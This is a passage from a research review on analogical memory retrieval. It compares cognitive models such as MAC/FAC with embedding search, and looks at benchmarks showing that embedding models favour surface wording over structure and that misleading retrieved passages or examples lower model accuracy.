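MAC/FAC's main competitor was ARCS, a model by Paul Thagard, Keith Holyoak and others that uses meaning, structure and the user's goals together, without a separate fast filter. Forbus and colleagues compared the two programs and found that ARCS was roughly a hundred times slower. With Karla's story and 100 fables in memory, ARCS also ranked surface matches below stories that shared only separate events, which is the reverse of what people do. However, Forbus and colleagues had built MAC/FAC themselves, and ARCS can model competition between memories, which MAC/FAC cannot.

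An experiment with proverbs offers some independent support for two stages. Schumacher and Gentner gave people a list of proverbs to read, then new proverbs that resembled the old ones in either wording or structure. People who wrote down whatever came to mind recalled about twice as many surface matches as structural ones. Schumacher and Gentner asked others to report only structural matches, and as many as possible. This second group reported far fewer surface matches, but no more structural ones than the first group. They could apparently control which memories they accepted, but not which ones came to mind.

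MAC/FAC may also explain why experts recall more analogues, even if they search memory the same way novices do. If an expert describes many cases with the same relational concepts, those concepts appear in the content vectors, and the quick comparison can match them. Forbus and colleagues also point out that people often search repeatedly and redescribe the problem as they go, so a later search may find a case that an earlier one missed.

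### What an embedding model learns to put together

A search would compare vectors because doing so takes little computation, but a vector could in principle record structure, depending on how it is made. Forbus and colleagues tried content vectors that listed only relations, not attributes. These reproduced the human order under some settings, but MAC then had to pass about half the memory to FAC, so listing relations without their arrangement did little to narrow the search.

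In embedding search, training determines what the vectors record. The usual design encodes each text separately as a single vector, so the program can encode the stored texts in advance and run the model only once for each query. With a million texts and 1,536 numbers per vector, comparing the query with every text takes about 1.5 billion multiplications, or about a second on a modern processor. Having a language model read the query together with each stored text would mean running the model a million times for each query.

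The model learns from pairs of texts that belong together. A common training objective, InfoNCE, rewards it for giving a query's partner a larger share of the total score:

share = e^(partner's similarity/τ) ÷ sum of e^(similarity/τ) over all the texts

The constant τ controls how much small differences in cosine count. Suppose τ is 0.1, the partner has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and the only other text has a cosine of 0.6. The partner's share is then 0.88. Raising the partner's cosine to 0.9 increases the share to 0.95, and so does lowering the other text's cosine to 0.5. Training therefore raises the query's cosine with its partner and lowers its cosine with other texts.

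The result depends on which texts count as partners. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Contriever, a widely used embedding model, chooses them. Its basic version learns without human labels, treating segments of the same document as partners and other texts in the same training batch as non-partners. Two segments of an article about a flood will usually share a topic, names and many words. A passage about a bank failure would count as a non-partner even if the failure worked in exactly the same way as the flood, so training would push the two embeddings apart.

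Other models learn from questions paired with passages that people have judged relevant. This teaches them more about what a question means, but a passage that answers a question about a river usually mentions the river too. Fayyaz and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Ori Ram and others, which found that models trained on such pairs tend to rely heavily on shared words.

### Tests of surface bias

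Fayyaz and colleagues measured such preferences with short factual questions and passages adapted from Wikipedia. Each test used 250 questions and compared the scores a model gave to two passages for each question. One test changed only how the passage named its subject. For "When was Seyhun born?", one passage called the man "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun", and both gave his date of birth. The models consistently gave higher scores to the passage whose name matched the question. The t-statistics, which measure how consistent a difference is, were 14.4 and 16.6 for two leading models, and anything above 2 would be significant.

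Another test compared a passage containing the answer with one that mentioned the subject but not the answer. Most models scored the passage with the answer higher. The version of Contriever trained without labelled data scored it lower, which Fayyaz and colleagues attribute to its training.

One test combined several biases. The models chose between a passage that repeated the subject's name but gave no answer and a passage that contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after it. All eight models chose the passage without the answer more than 90% of the time. Six of them, all of which use one vector per text, chose the right passage in at most 2.4% of cases. The figure was 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a newer model trained for searches that need reasoning. It was 7.6% for ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each word or part of a word, so using more vectors did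 not solve the problem.

These tests show that a passage can score highly because it contains a matching name, even if it is no use to the person asking. The figures aren't an estimate of how often ordinary searches fail, because the researchers built the passages to exploit every weakness at once. The tests also used factual questions, so they aren't direct evidence about analogies.

### What a single vector can lose

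The model has to reduce all the words in a text to one vector. Contriever does this by averaging the vectors of the words or parts of words. If every word had a fixed vector, "Helen attracted Jeff" and "Jeff attracted Helen" would have the same average. Modern models adjust each word's vector to its position and its neighbours before averaging, so the two sentences can end up with different vectors. But those vectors will be far apart only if the model has learned to separate such sentences, and training on pairs of texts about the same topic seldom teaches it to.

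Averaging a document into a single vector also dilutes each part of it. Fayyaz and colleagues found that models scored a sentence containing the answer higher on its own than with the rest of its document attached. They think this is probably because unrelated material "pollutes" the vector. The few lines that explain what caused what in a long record of a past case could be diluted in the same way.

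Embedding-based retrieval also has a mathematical limit. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how many numbers a vector needs for a search to be able to return every possible set of k texts from a store of n. They require all vectors to have length 1 and each text in the set to score at least 2γ higher than every text outside it, where γ is a safety margin.

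Their proof starts with two different sets. At least one text, A, is only in the first set, and at least one, B, is only in the second. The query for the first set must score A above B by 2γ, and the query for the second must score B above A by the same amount. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Every set needs its own query vector, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many points at that distance. Comparing volumes gives

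number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With a margin of γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 11^d. For a store of a million texts, a search needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair, at least 425 to return any set of 100, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. The larger of the two OpenAI models has 3,072.

These are minimum requirements, and real models probably need more. To find the best possible case, Weller and colleagues dropped the text and adjusted the vectors directly until they gave the right answers. Even then, returning every pair from 100 items took about 18 dimensions, although the formula requires only 4. From tests on small stores, they estimate that 512 dimensions could handle all pairs from about 500,000 texts, and 4,096 dimensions all pairs from about 250 million. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the sizes tested, and they ignore the further constraints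 that language imposes.

This argument depends heavily on the margin by which the right texts outscore the others. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that if any margin will do, however small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of up to k texts from a store of any size. The proof places the texts at points along a line and uses the query as a formula for a curve that is above zero at the chosen points and below zero at the rest. To pick out k points, the curve has to cross zero at most 2k times, which a polynomial of degree 2k can do. Such a polynomial has 2k + 1 coefficients, which are the numbers in the query vector. Five dimensions would therefore be enough to retrieve any pair of texts. This is compatible with Weller and colleagues' bound, which shrinks towards zero as the margin does. But rounding or noise would easily upset a search that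 relies on tiny differences in score.

Neither result explains a preference for surface similarity. The theorem limits how many groupings one set of vectors can support, but training determines which ones. The formula requires only 6 dimensions to find a single analogue among a million cases, so the number of dimensions is unlikely to be the obstacle. Retrieval is difficult because people may want to group the same cases in several ways. The town's flood belongs with other floods for one query and with the bank failure for another, and a single vector has to represent it for both.

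### Relational information that the score does not use

A language model may represent relations that a similarity score ignores. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested this with sets of three short stories: an original, an analogy and a distractor with similar nouns. They gave a language model the original with one of the other two and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from this activity whether the second story was the analogy or the distractor. In the model's middle layers, probes were right 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

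Lee and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of the stories word by word. The original matched the analogy better than the distractor when the model correctly chose the analogy, but often matched the distractor better when the model chose wrongly.

However, the model in this study read both stories together, whereas an embedding search encodes them separately. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) came closer to the conditions of a search in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. They took separate representations of 872 short narratives from Llama 3 models and ranked candidates by how well they paralleled a given narrative. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, cosine similarity scored 0.32. Probes trained on the same representations reached 0.35, so cosine similarity left some information unused, but not much.

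GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 on the same kind of task when they read the narratives and rated the candidates directly. These models are also much more capable, so their scores don't show that reading the texts together helps. Two Llama models that rated candidates the same way scored only about 0.35, no better than the probes.

None of the models in these two studies was built for search, and a probe can find information that a model never uses. The evidence suggests that language models can represent shared structure, at least when they read both texts. It gives little reason to think that replacing the cosine with a better formula would recover much of that structure from vectors made separately for each text.

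### The "kind world" argument

Favouring surface similarity may still be sensible, because things that look alike usually work alike. Gentner and colleagues call this the "kind world" hypothesis: something that looks like a tiger probably is one. Evidence from everyday memory fits the hypothesis. Most of the memories evoked by the Geneva group's first set of anecdotes matched the anecdotes in both pattern and setting.

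Gentner and colleagues add that a memory organised by structure might produce too many results. A person knows of countless cases in which one thing causes another, and most would be no help with a flood. Beginners have a further reason to rely on objects and settings, because they don't yet know which relations matter in a subject. If they stored only an abstract summary, they might discard the details they later needed. Objects are also likely to keep their place in a person's thinking when theories change, so they remain a reliable way back to old memories. (Gentner and colleagues also consider a less flattering explanation, that surface-based recall is a leftover from an earlier stage of evolution.)

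These arguments are plausible, but they are mostly conjectures about why such a memory would be useful. How well the shortcut works depends on how often entries that look similar in a particular store also share a structure. Besides near-misses and analogues from other fields, it can also have trouble when all the entries look alike. If an agent has stored hundreds of tasks from the same website, shared words are little help in finding the ones that need the same procedure.

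Matching names and topics helps an embedding model find facts, but it can produce the wrong results when the query is a problem to solve. Weller and colleagues describe a test in which the query is a programming problem and the right results are other problems that need the same technique, even though one might be about coins and another about staircases.

### How far the comparison with human memory goes

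MAC and a basic embedding search both reduce each case to a vector, compare vectors with little computation, and keep a short list. The full case remains in the store, so a later step can examine its structure if the case makes the list. Both methods can rank a near-miss above an analogue.

Similar behaviour doesn't show that people and embedding models share a mechanism. MAC/FAC is only a theory of human memory, and its fit to the recall data doesn't prove that the brain computes dot products. Its content vectors also come from descriptions in which researchers have already named each relation, whereas an embedding model starts from ordinary text and has to learn which differences matter.

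People recall more analogues as they gain expertise, and Gentner suggests that learning a field's technical terms may help them form useful schemas. An embedding model changes only when someone retrains it. But its designers can choose its training pairs, so they could label the flood and the bank failure as a matching pair, and each search would take no more computation.

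## Do current embedding models find structure when the wording changes?

Current embedding models only partly find structure when the wording changes. In tests on mathematical problems, the better models often place an equivalent problem with different wording among the first ten results, even in a store of more than 100,000, but they usually rank something with closer wording above it. This is most harmful when the closer wording comes with a different solution. The tests with the most dramatic results contain many such cases because researchers deliberately included them.

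### Mathematical problems in disguise

Mathematics suits this kind of test because a problem can be completely reworded and remain the same problem. *MathNet* (Alshammari, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects 30,676 problems from mathematical olympiads and related contests in 47 countries. One part of the benchmark, MathNet-Retrieve, uses about 15,000 of these. For each, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote equivalent problems at three levels of disguise, along with about three near-misses.

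Its instructions required the equivalents to look very different from the original but be solvable by the same method. The near-misses had to look almost the same but need a different method, for example because of a flipped sign, a changed exponent or a reversed inequality. Gemini and GPT-5 then checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which both models agreed.

One original comes from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find every positive integer n such that, for each divisor d of n, d + 1 also divides n or is prime. The number 12 qualifies because adding 1 to each of its divisors gives 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 13, each of which divides 12 or is prime. The number 6 does not qualify because 3 divides 6, but 4 neither divides 6 nor is prime.

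| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Easy disguise | The letters become m and k, and the two options swap places |
| Medium disguise | "d + 1 divides n" becomes a statement about remainders, and "is prime" becomes "has exactly two divisors" |
| Hard disguise | A theatre manager arranges n seats in equal rows; for every row length d that fits, d + 1 is either prime or another length that fits |
| Near-miss | Whenever d² divides n + 1, either d − 1 divides n or d + 1 is prime |

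The theatre version has the same solutions as the original. The near-miss keeps the original's phrasing but changes the solutions. For example, 6 now qualifies because the only square that divides 7 is 1, and 1 + 1 is prime.

Alshammari and colleagues used each original as a query and ranked a store of 117,088 problems by cosine similarity. The table gives results for three of the models they tested, including the larger of the two OpenAI models described earlier. *Hit@k* is the share of searches in which a correct item is among the first k results.

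| Embedding model | Easy: Hit@1 | Easy: Hit@10 | Medium: Hit@1 | Medium: Hit@10 | Hard: Hit@1 | Hard: Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 | 11.36% | 96.93% | 2.46% | 91.63% | 0.01% | 53.67% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14.76% | 92.13% | 2.91% | 87.22% | 0.01% | 36.87% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 6.79% | 86.93% | 1.63% | 81.88% | 0.00% | 15.60% |

A Hit@1 of 0.01% means the theatre-style version came first for one or two queries out of 15,000. The scoring makes this look worse than it is, because all three disguises of a problem are in the store together and only one counts as correct in each test. When the search for a hard disguise returns the easy one first, that result counts as a miss even though it is equivalent to the query.

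In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) ran 500 of these queries against the full store and sorted the misses by type. Their counts and Hit@1 scores together show what ranked first.

| First result | gemini-embedding-001 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss of the same problem | 420 | 446 |
| Easy disguise | 61 | 43 |
| Medium disguise | 13 | 7 |
| Hard disguise | 0 | 0 |
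| Some other problem | 6 | 4 |

The first result was a true equivalent in 14.8% of searches with the Gemini model and 10.0% with the Qwen model. Both rates are well above zero but still poor. A system that used only the first result would have received a near-miss at least 84% of the time.

The hard disguises also have little chance of ranking first, because each competes with about five items that resemble the query more closely: three near-misses and two lighter disguises. If all five rank above it, a hard disguise can place no higher than sixth. This helps explain why Rashid and Kellis found the hard disguise among the Gemini model's first five results in only 10.0% of searches, but among its first ten in 55.4%.

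Rashid and Kellis sum up their mathematical results by saying that retrieval succeeds and ranking fails. This is fair for the easy disguises, for which Hit@10 was 97.6% with the Gemini model and 95.2% with the Qwen model, but too generous for the hard ones, for which the Qwen model's Hit@10 was only 21.0%. Near-misses cannot explain these failures, because whenever a hard disguise missed the first ten, its relatives could fill only about half of those places. Roughly five problems with no planted connection to the query must have ranked above it.

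However, a random choice of ten problems would include the right one less than 0.01% of the time, so even 21.0% shows that the model detected some similarity. That similarity may not have been purely structural, because the theatre problem still mentions primes and divisors, which are rare in problems about real theatres.

MathNet-Retrieve also tests a narrower kind of structural similarity than the one the river and the bank share. Alshammari and colleagues distinguish "invariance", where two problems are the same but expressed differently, from "resonance", where different problems can be solved with the same idea or proof strategy. The disguises are all cases of invariance. An analogue from another field would usually be a case of resonance, and a model that has trouble recognising the same problem in other words may well have more trouble recognising a different problem with the same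 solution.

### The flipped inequality

One query in the study by Rashid and Kellis shows how small the differences in score can be. The problem asks for which positive integers n the inequality

√(x − 1) + √(x − 2) + … + √(x − n) < x

holds for every real number x from n upwards. The first five results were all versions of this problem.

| Rank | Cosine with the query | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | Near-miss: identical text, with < changed to > |
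| 2 | 0.840 | Near-miss: a product in place of the sum |
| 3 | 0.831 | Medium disguise |
| 4 | 0.821 | Easy disguise, the correct answer in this test |
| 5 | 0.816 | Near-miss: cube roots in place of square roots |

The easy disguise only renames n as m and writes the sum in compact notation. The top-ranked near-miss changes a single character, which flips the inequality. The flipped inequality fails for every n, because the sum must be smaller than x whenever x is greater than n². A solver who recalled this one-line argument would still have to solve the original problem.

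The remaining results were all unrelated and scored between 0.75 and 0.79. The model had separated the problems related to this one from the unrelated ones, but among the related problems, its scores tracked similarity in wording more closely than similarity in mathematics.

In 95.2% to 99.8% of the misses, depending on the model and the level of disguise, the top-ranked item was closer in wording to the query than the right answer was. Much of this follows from how the benchmark was made, since Gemini was told to write near-misses that looked like the original and equivalents that didn't. The figures confirm that the near-misses mislead models as intended, but they don't show how often a model would follow the wording in text that wasn't designed to mislead it.

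Small margins also make the results fragile. Rashid and Kellis ran the same Qwen model on two servers and got almost identical embeddings, with an average cosine of 0.9947. Yet for hard disguises, 17 queries had the right answer in the top ten on one server but not the other, while only one query showed the reverse. The mathematical results on embedding size would lead us to expect this kind of sensitivity to rounding and noise.

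### Equivalents without planted near-misses

Removing the near-misses makes the task easier but doesn't solve the problem. In *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) built 270 pairs of statements that express the same mathematics in the language of two different fields. One pair describes the map that leaves everything as it is. In set theory, this is a function that sends each element of a set to itself. In category theory, which describes objects only through the arrows between them, it is an arrow that changes nothing when combined with any other arrow.

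The researchers embedded all 540 statements and searched for each one's partner. Octen-Embedding-8B, the best of six existing models, ranked the partner first 25.0% of the time and in the top ten 77.4% of the time. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 17.0% and 63.0%, and the weakest model scored 2.8% and 19.3%. Guessing would put the partner first about 0.2% of the time, so all six models captured some of the shared meaning. But the statements mostly clustered by field. In a plot of 30 pairs about vectors, statements in the language of vector spaces were in one region and their equivalents in the more general language of modules were in another.

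This test is also deliberately hard. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs, and the researchers then edited them to make the wording less similar. The same models did far better with duplicate questions that people had posted on MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians. Octen and the Qwen model both scored about 0.86 on a scale where 1 means all the duplicates come first. People who ask the same question probably tend to come from the same field and use the same terms, so similar wording usually goes with similar meaning here.

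The stories in programming contest problems naturally disguise the algorithms needed to solve them. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three problems. In the first, a shopper with a fixed budget wants the most expensive gift they can afford from a price-ordered list. In the second, the shopper wants a set of gifts whose total price comes as close to the budget as possible without exceeding it. In the third, an engineer on a spaceship needs the strongest energy crystal below a safety limit. The first and third need the same algorithm, a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. The second is a knapsack problem, which requires comparing combinations of gifts.

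Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five disguised but equivalent versions of each problem, then tested how well older search methods found them. BM25, which scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight, ranked one of the five first in 13.1% of searches. DPR, an embedding model from 2020, did so in only 3.9%. These methods are too old for the results to show what current models can do, but the results show that an embedding model can do worse at this task than word matching.

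Shared words also matter when the search is for an analogy rather than an equivalent. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) used embeddings to search for the familiar concept that would best explain an unfamiliar one. The search found the right concept more often, and ranked it higher, when the names of the two concepts had more words in common.

### Household tasks with unfamiliar objects

An agent searching its memory faces a similar problem. If it has learned to clean an apple and put it in a cabinet, that experience should help it clean a salt shaker and put it in a drawer. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Kohar and Krishnan, 2025) tested whether a search would find related experience like this when the objects differ. The tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with six types of task: placing one object, placing two, examining an object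 under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it.

In the first experiment, the store held 78 trajectories. Half of the 36 queries were tasks with objects that appeared in the store, and half were tasks with new objects. GPT-5 judged how relevant each retrieved trajectory was. The scores in the table are mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant result ranks above every irrelevant one.

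| What the search compared | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 0.815 | 0.469 |
| Embeddings of the actions | 0.756 | 0.488 |
| Embeddings of the actions, task and objects | 0.794 | 0.565 |

Kohar and Krishnan call this drop a "generalization cliff". The drop was much smaller for embeddings of summaries that left out the objects' names. The researchers blame the averaging of word vectors, described earlier, which would make "take the apple, then heat it" hard to distinguish from "heat the apple, then take it". Their explanation is plausible, but the benchmark's experiments don't compare trajectories with reordered copies.

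The drop is also uncertain. All the embeddings came from one small model, MiniLM, which produces only 384 numbers per text. With 18 queries in each group, a few unusual tasks could change the averages noticeably. Besides involving different objects, the two groups differed in how many relevant trajectories were in the store. The familiar tasks consistently had plenty, but some of the unfamiliar ones had only two, which makes a search more likely to fail.

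GPT-5's relevance judgements are another weak point. When people labelled 200 of the retrieved trajectories, their agreement with GPT-5 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. According to Kohar and Krishnan, people often saw some use in a trajectory that GPT-5 had scored as irrelevant. If so, the scores underestimate how many of the retrieved trajectories could have helped.

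Kohar and Krishnan built a second test to correct the imbalance in the store, with 336 trajectories and 40 new tasks that each had at least eight relevant trajectories. Embeddings of the full trajectories now scored 0.79, about the same as on the familiar tasks in the first experiment. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different stores, and all 40 new tasks were unfamiliar, so the second test can't measure a drop from familiar to unfamiliar tasks. The task selection also made the search easier, because each task had to share at least two keywords with eight or more trajectories. The second test therefore does not confirm the sharp drop on unfamiliar tasks, and if anything it suggests that having enough relevant trajectories in the store makes up for much of it.

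### A stricter test of the same tasks

Rashid and Kellis reused the 336 trajectories and corrected several of these weaknesses. They replaced the GPT-5 judgements with labels based on ALFWorld's six task types, labelled every trajectory, and found no errors in the samples they checked by hand. They raised the number of queries to 118 and added the two stronger embedding models from their mathematical test. Because every trajectory had a label, they could also calculate exactly how often a random choice would be right.

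They then scored the first result under three definitions of a correct answer. All three require the right type of task, and two also require the details to differ. A receptacle is where the object ends up, such as a drawer or a sofa.

| What counts as correct | Random choice | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | gemini-embedding-001 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
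| Same procedure, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same procedure, different object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

All three models score below chance in the bottom row. Rashid and Kellis conclude that literal words lower the ranking of trajectories that share only their procedure with the query. The numbers support that conclusion, but we can infer little from them about how good the retrieved guidance was.

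With the Qwen model, the first result had the right procedure for 89 of the 118 queries. In 68 of those 89 cases, it also had the same object as the query, so the strict measures count it as a miss. For the query "Place a remote control on the sofa", an agent could learn what it needed from an example of putting a newspaper on the sofa or one of putting a remote control in an armchair. When only the object has to differ, the newspaper example would count as correct and the remote control example would not.

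A score below chance on the strict measures shows that the models prefer shared objects, but not that they ignore the procedure or that an agent relying on them would usually receive the wrong guidance. Suppose a search always returned a trajectory with the same procedure and the same object whenever the store had one. These would be literal similarities, in the terms used for Karla's stories, and the best possible matches. The search would still score close to zero, well below chance, because a random choice seldom lands on the same object.

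The same figures give some evidence that the stronger models respond to the procedure when the object changes. The Qwen model's first result had the wrong procedure for 29 queries and the right procedure with a different object for 21. At least 42% of its different-object results therefore had the right procedure (21 of 50, if all 29 wrong results also involved different objects), compared with about 15% for a random choice. The equivalent minimum for the Gemini model is 38%. For MiniLM it is 16%, which is too close to chance to show whether the model responds to the procedure.

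The errors in the top row matter most for anyone building an agent. Even with the two stronger models, about a quarter of first results had the wrong procedure, such as instructions for cooling something that the agent should heat. With MiniLM, the small model that Kohar and Krishnan used, half did.

### When shared words help

Before comparing more resource-intensive methods, Rashid and Kellis tried a deliberately simple one, a word-overlap control that used no knowledge of mathematics or housework. They took the first ten results from each embedding search and sorted them again by wording alone. Their score averaged three things: the share of words the two texts had in common, how few character edits would turn one text into the other, and how similar they were in length.

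To compare results across tests, they divided the change in Hit@1 by the largest possible gain from reordering ten results, which is Hit@10 minus Hit@1. For easy mathematical disguises, the control lowered Hit@1 by 9.1% of this gap with the Gemini model and 4.8% with the Qwen model, leaving Hit@1 at about 4% with both. For hard disguises, Hit@1 did not change, but it was already zero and could not fall.

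In the household tasks, the same control helped. When a correct trajectory had to involve a different object, sorting by wording closed 25.9% of the gap for the Qwen model, 36.4% for the Gemini model and 32.1% for MiniLM.

The way the two benchmarks were made explains the reversal. In MathNet-Retrieve, the wrong answers were written to share more of the query's wording than the right answers do, so sorting by wording pushes the right answers down. The instructions for the household tasks usually name the procedure, and nobody rewrote them to mislead a search, so a task with "heat" in its instructions probably involves heating. Rashid and Kellis checked this on 40 of the queries by comparing only a list of 14 action verbs. The verbs alone produced most of the improvement, and the nouns contributed little.

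Some shared words describe structure, so they aren't always misleading. "Heat" names a relation between an agent and an object, much like the relations MAC/FAC counts in its content vectors. A search that matched verbs and ignored nouns would do well on these household tasks, but it would still fail when an instruction described the procedure in unusual words.

Part of the improvement may come simply from comparing less text. The embedding search compared each instruction with a stored trajectory's full record of observations and actions, while the control compared it only with the short task description at the top. Unrelated material dilutes an embedding, so leaving out the rest of the record could help by itself. An embedding search over the task descriptions alone would help show how much of the improvement comes from this.

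Whether sorting by wording raises or lowers the score is still a useful check on a benchmark. If it lowers the score, the wrong answers tend to look more like the query than the right ones do, and an embedding model's poor result partly reflects that design. If it raises the score, a good result may come from matching words and doesn't show that the model can find structure. A team could run the same check on its own store with little extra work once someone had labelled the right answers for a sample of queries. Only two benchmarks have been tested so far, so the check is a sensible rule of thumb rather than an established method.

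### How common near-misses are in real collections

Every problem in MathNet-Retrieve has near-misses because researchers had them made, but most collections are unplanned. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence about unplanned collections, although its main question was whether the training data of a language model, Olmo 3, contained disguised versions of the problems later used to test it.

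They embedded about 260 gigabytes of the training data and searched it for the closest matches to problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises such as flattening a nested list, and CodeForces, a set of contest problems with longer stories. A language model then judged whether each match was equivalent, meaning that it posed the same task or a more general one, or supplied the idea needed to solve the problem.

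| Collection | First result is an equivalent | At least one equivalent in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | about 90% | 100% |
| CodeForces | 28% | 76% |

The closest text was usually a real match for simple exercises, but usually not for contest problems. For nearly half of the contest problems, the search ranked something else first even though an equivalent was among the first 100 results. A likely reason is that there are only so many ways to ask for a flattened list, and the training data contains many of them, whereas a contest problem can present a standard algorithm through almost any story.

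The first result was not an equivalent for 72% of contest problems, but the share that were near-misses is probably much lower. The 72% includes texts that had little to do with the problem as well as ones that would have misled a solver. It also includes some true equivalents, because the judging model missed 30% of the contest pairs in which human annotators had found that one problem contained the other. The texts also came from training data, not a store of worked examples, so many of them would never be in an agent's memory.

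Grouping the sampled matches by cosine gives a more direct estimate of how many are near-misses. Among those with a cosine above 0.8, 60% to 85% were equivalents, and the other 15% to 40% did not contain the solution. At the low end of the sampled scores, almost none were equivalents. A high score is therefore evidence that two problems match, but it is far from conclusive.

A different embedding model might have ranked more of the equivalents first. Spiesberger and colleagues used llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which was second on a widely used leaderboard of embedding models at the time. The same model came last in the test by Ye and colleagues, where it ranked the right partner first only 2.8% of the time. So a high place on a general leaderboard doesn't reliably indicate how well a model finds the same idea in different words.

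None of these studies counts the near-misses in the memory of an agent doing real work. The household store has 336 trajectories but only 38 types of object, so each type appears in about nine or more trajectories on average, and these may involve several different procedures. This suggests that an agent that handles the same few objects, files or websites in many different ways will accumulate many near-misses in ordinary use, even if nobody adds them deliberately.

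## When does a misleading example change a model's answer?

A misleading passage can easily change a model's answer when the model has to take facts from its input. The effect of a misleading worked example is less certain. Retrieved examples have sharply lowered some models' scores, but the length of the examples may explain part of the loss. When researchers compared a deliberately bad example with a good one, neither changed accuracy detectably.

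### Why systems retrieve similar examples

Choosing worked examples by similarity became standard because it raised scores. In 2021, Jiachang Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3 did better with examples whose embeddings were most similar to the question's than with examples picked at random.

Two years later, Freda Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant material in a prompt lowers accuracy. According to *MUDDLE* (2026), later work found that the effect depends on how the material relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents help.

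### Distracting passages

Newer models that reason at length before answering still have this weakness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models questions from 11 test sets, with and without distracting text. Some distractors were random documents. Others were "hard" distractors, unhelpful text that a language model had written for each question.

The table shows results for four of the models on two of the test sets. MultihopRAG questions require facts from several passages, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

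| Model | MultihopRAG: no distractor | MultihopRAG: random | MultihopRAG: hard | AIME: no distractor | AIME: random | AIME: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 45.2 |

On MultihopRAG, hard distractors more than halved the scores of five of the seven models, while random documents usually did much less damage. On the mathematics problems, hard distractors and random documents did similar damage to every model except DeepSeek-R1. A text that resembles the question therefore seems most harmful when the task is to find facts, because the model can wrongly use the text as evidence.

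The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, exaggerates the typical loss. It comes from the weakest model and uses the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. With hard distractors, that model scored 0.8 on one of the 11 test sets, so its harmonic mean would have been below 9 even if it had scored 100 on the other ten. Its ordinary average fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

A single misleading document can lower a model's accuracy. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) describes a test that started from retrieved documents containing enough information to answer the question, then altered one of them. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, a language model's accuracy fell from 35.09% to 22.81% with a conflicting document and to 24.56% with an adversarial one.

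Researchers wrote or altered the distractors in both of these studies, but *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) used real Wikipedia passages found by a word-matching search. The passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. As they replaced easier filler, a disproportionate share of the total loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of them. A filter that removes most of the misleading passages may therefore recover much less than most of the lost accuracy.

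A misleading example can lower a model's score without lowering it below what the model would get with no examples. A test therefore needs two baselines, one with the original examples and one with none. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) compares altered worked examples with both. Only a score below the no-example baseline counts as negative transfer.

### Reasoning models with closely matched examples

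*From Harm to Help* by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) is the most detailed account of negative transfer from worked examples. DeepSeek's developers had stopped using worked examples in evaluations of their reasoning model, R1, because they were concerned that the usual examples lowered its scores. One possible reason was that those examples were written for older, weaker models, so Wang and colleagues tried much better ones.

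The researchers drew examples from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of mathematics, science, code and puzzle problems with long reasoning traces written by R1. For each test question, they retrieved the problems with the closest embeddings and put up to three in the prompt with their full reasoning. The test questions came from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers tested three Qwen3 models and two models trained on R1's traces, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters.

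All five models did worse with examples than without on both tests, and adding more examples lowered accuracy further. On AIME, one example cut accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three cut it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the loss was 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. Even the models trained on R1's reasoning did worse when given more examples of it.

However, this comparison cannot show how much of the loss came from the similarity of the examples, because it has no condition with equally long examples of unrelated problems. The average trace retrieved for an AIME question had 6,142 tokens (words or parts of words), so three would take up about 18,400. The researchers capped the context at 32,000 tokens. If that limit covered both the prompt and the answer, as it usually does, three examples would have used more than half of it and left some models too little room to finish.

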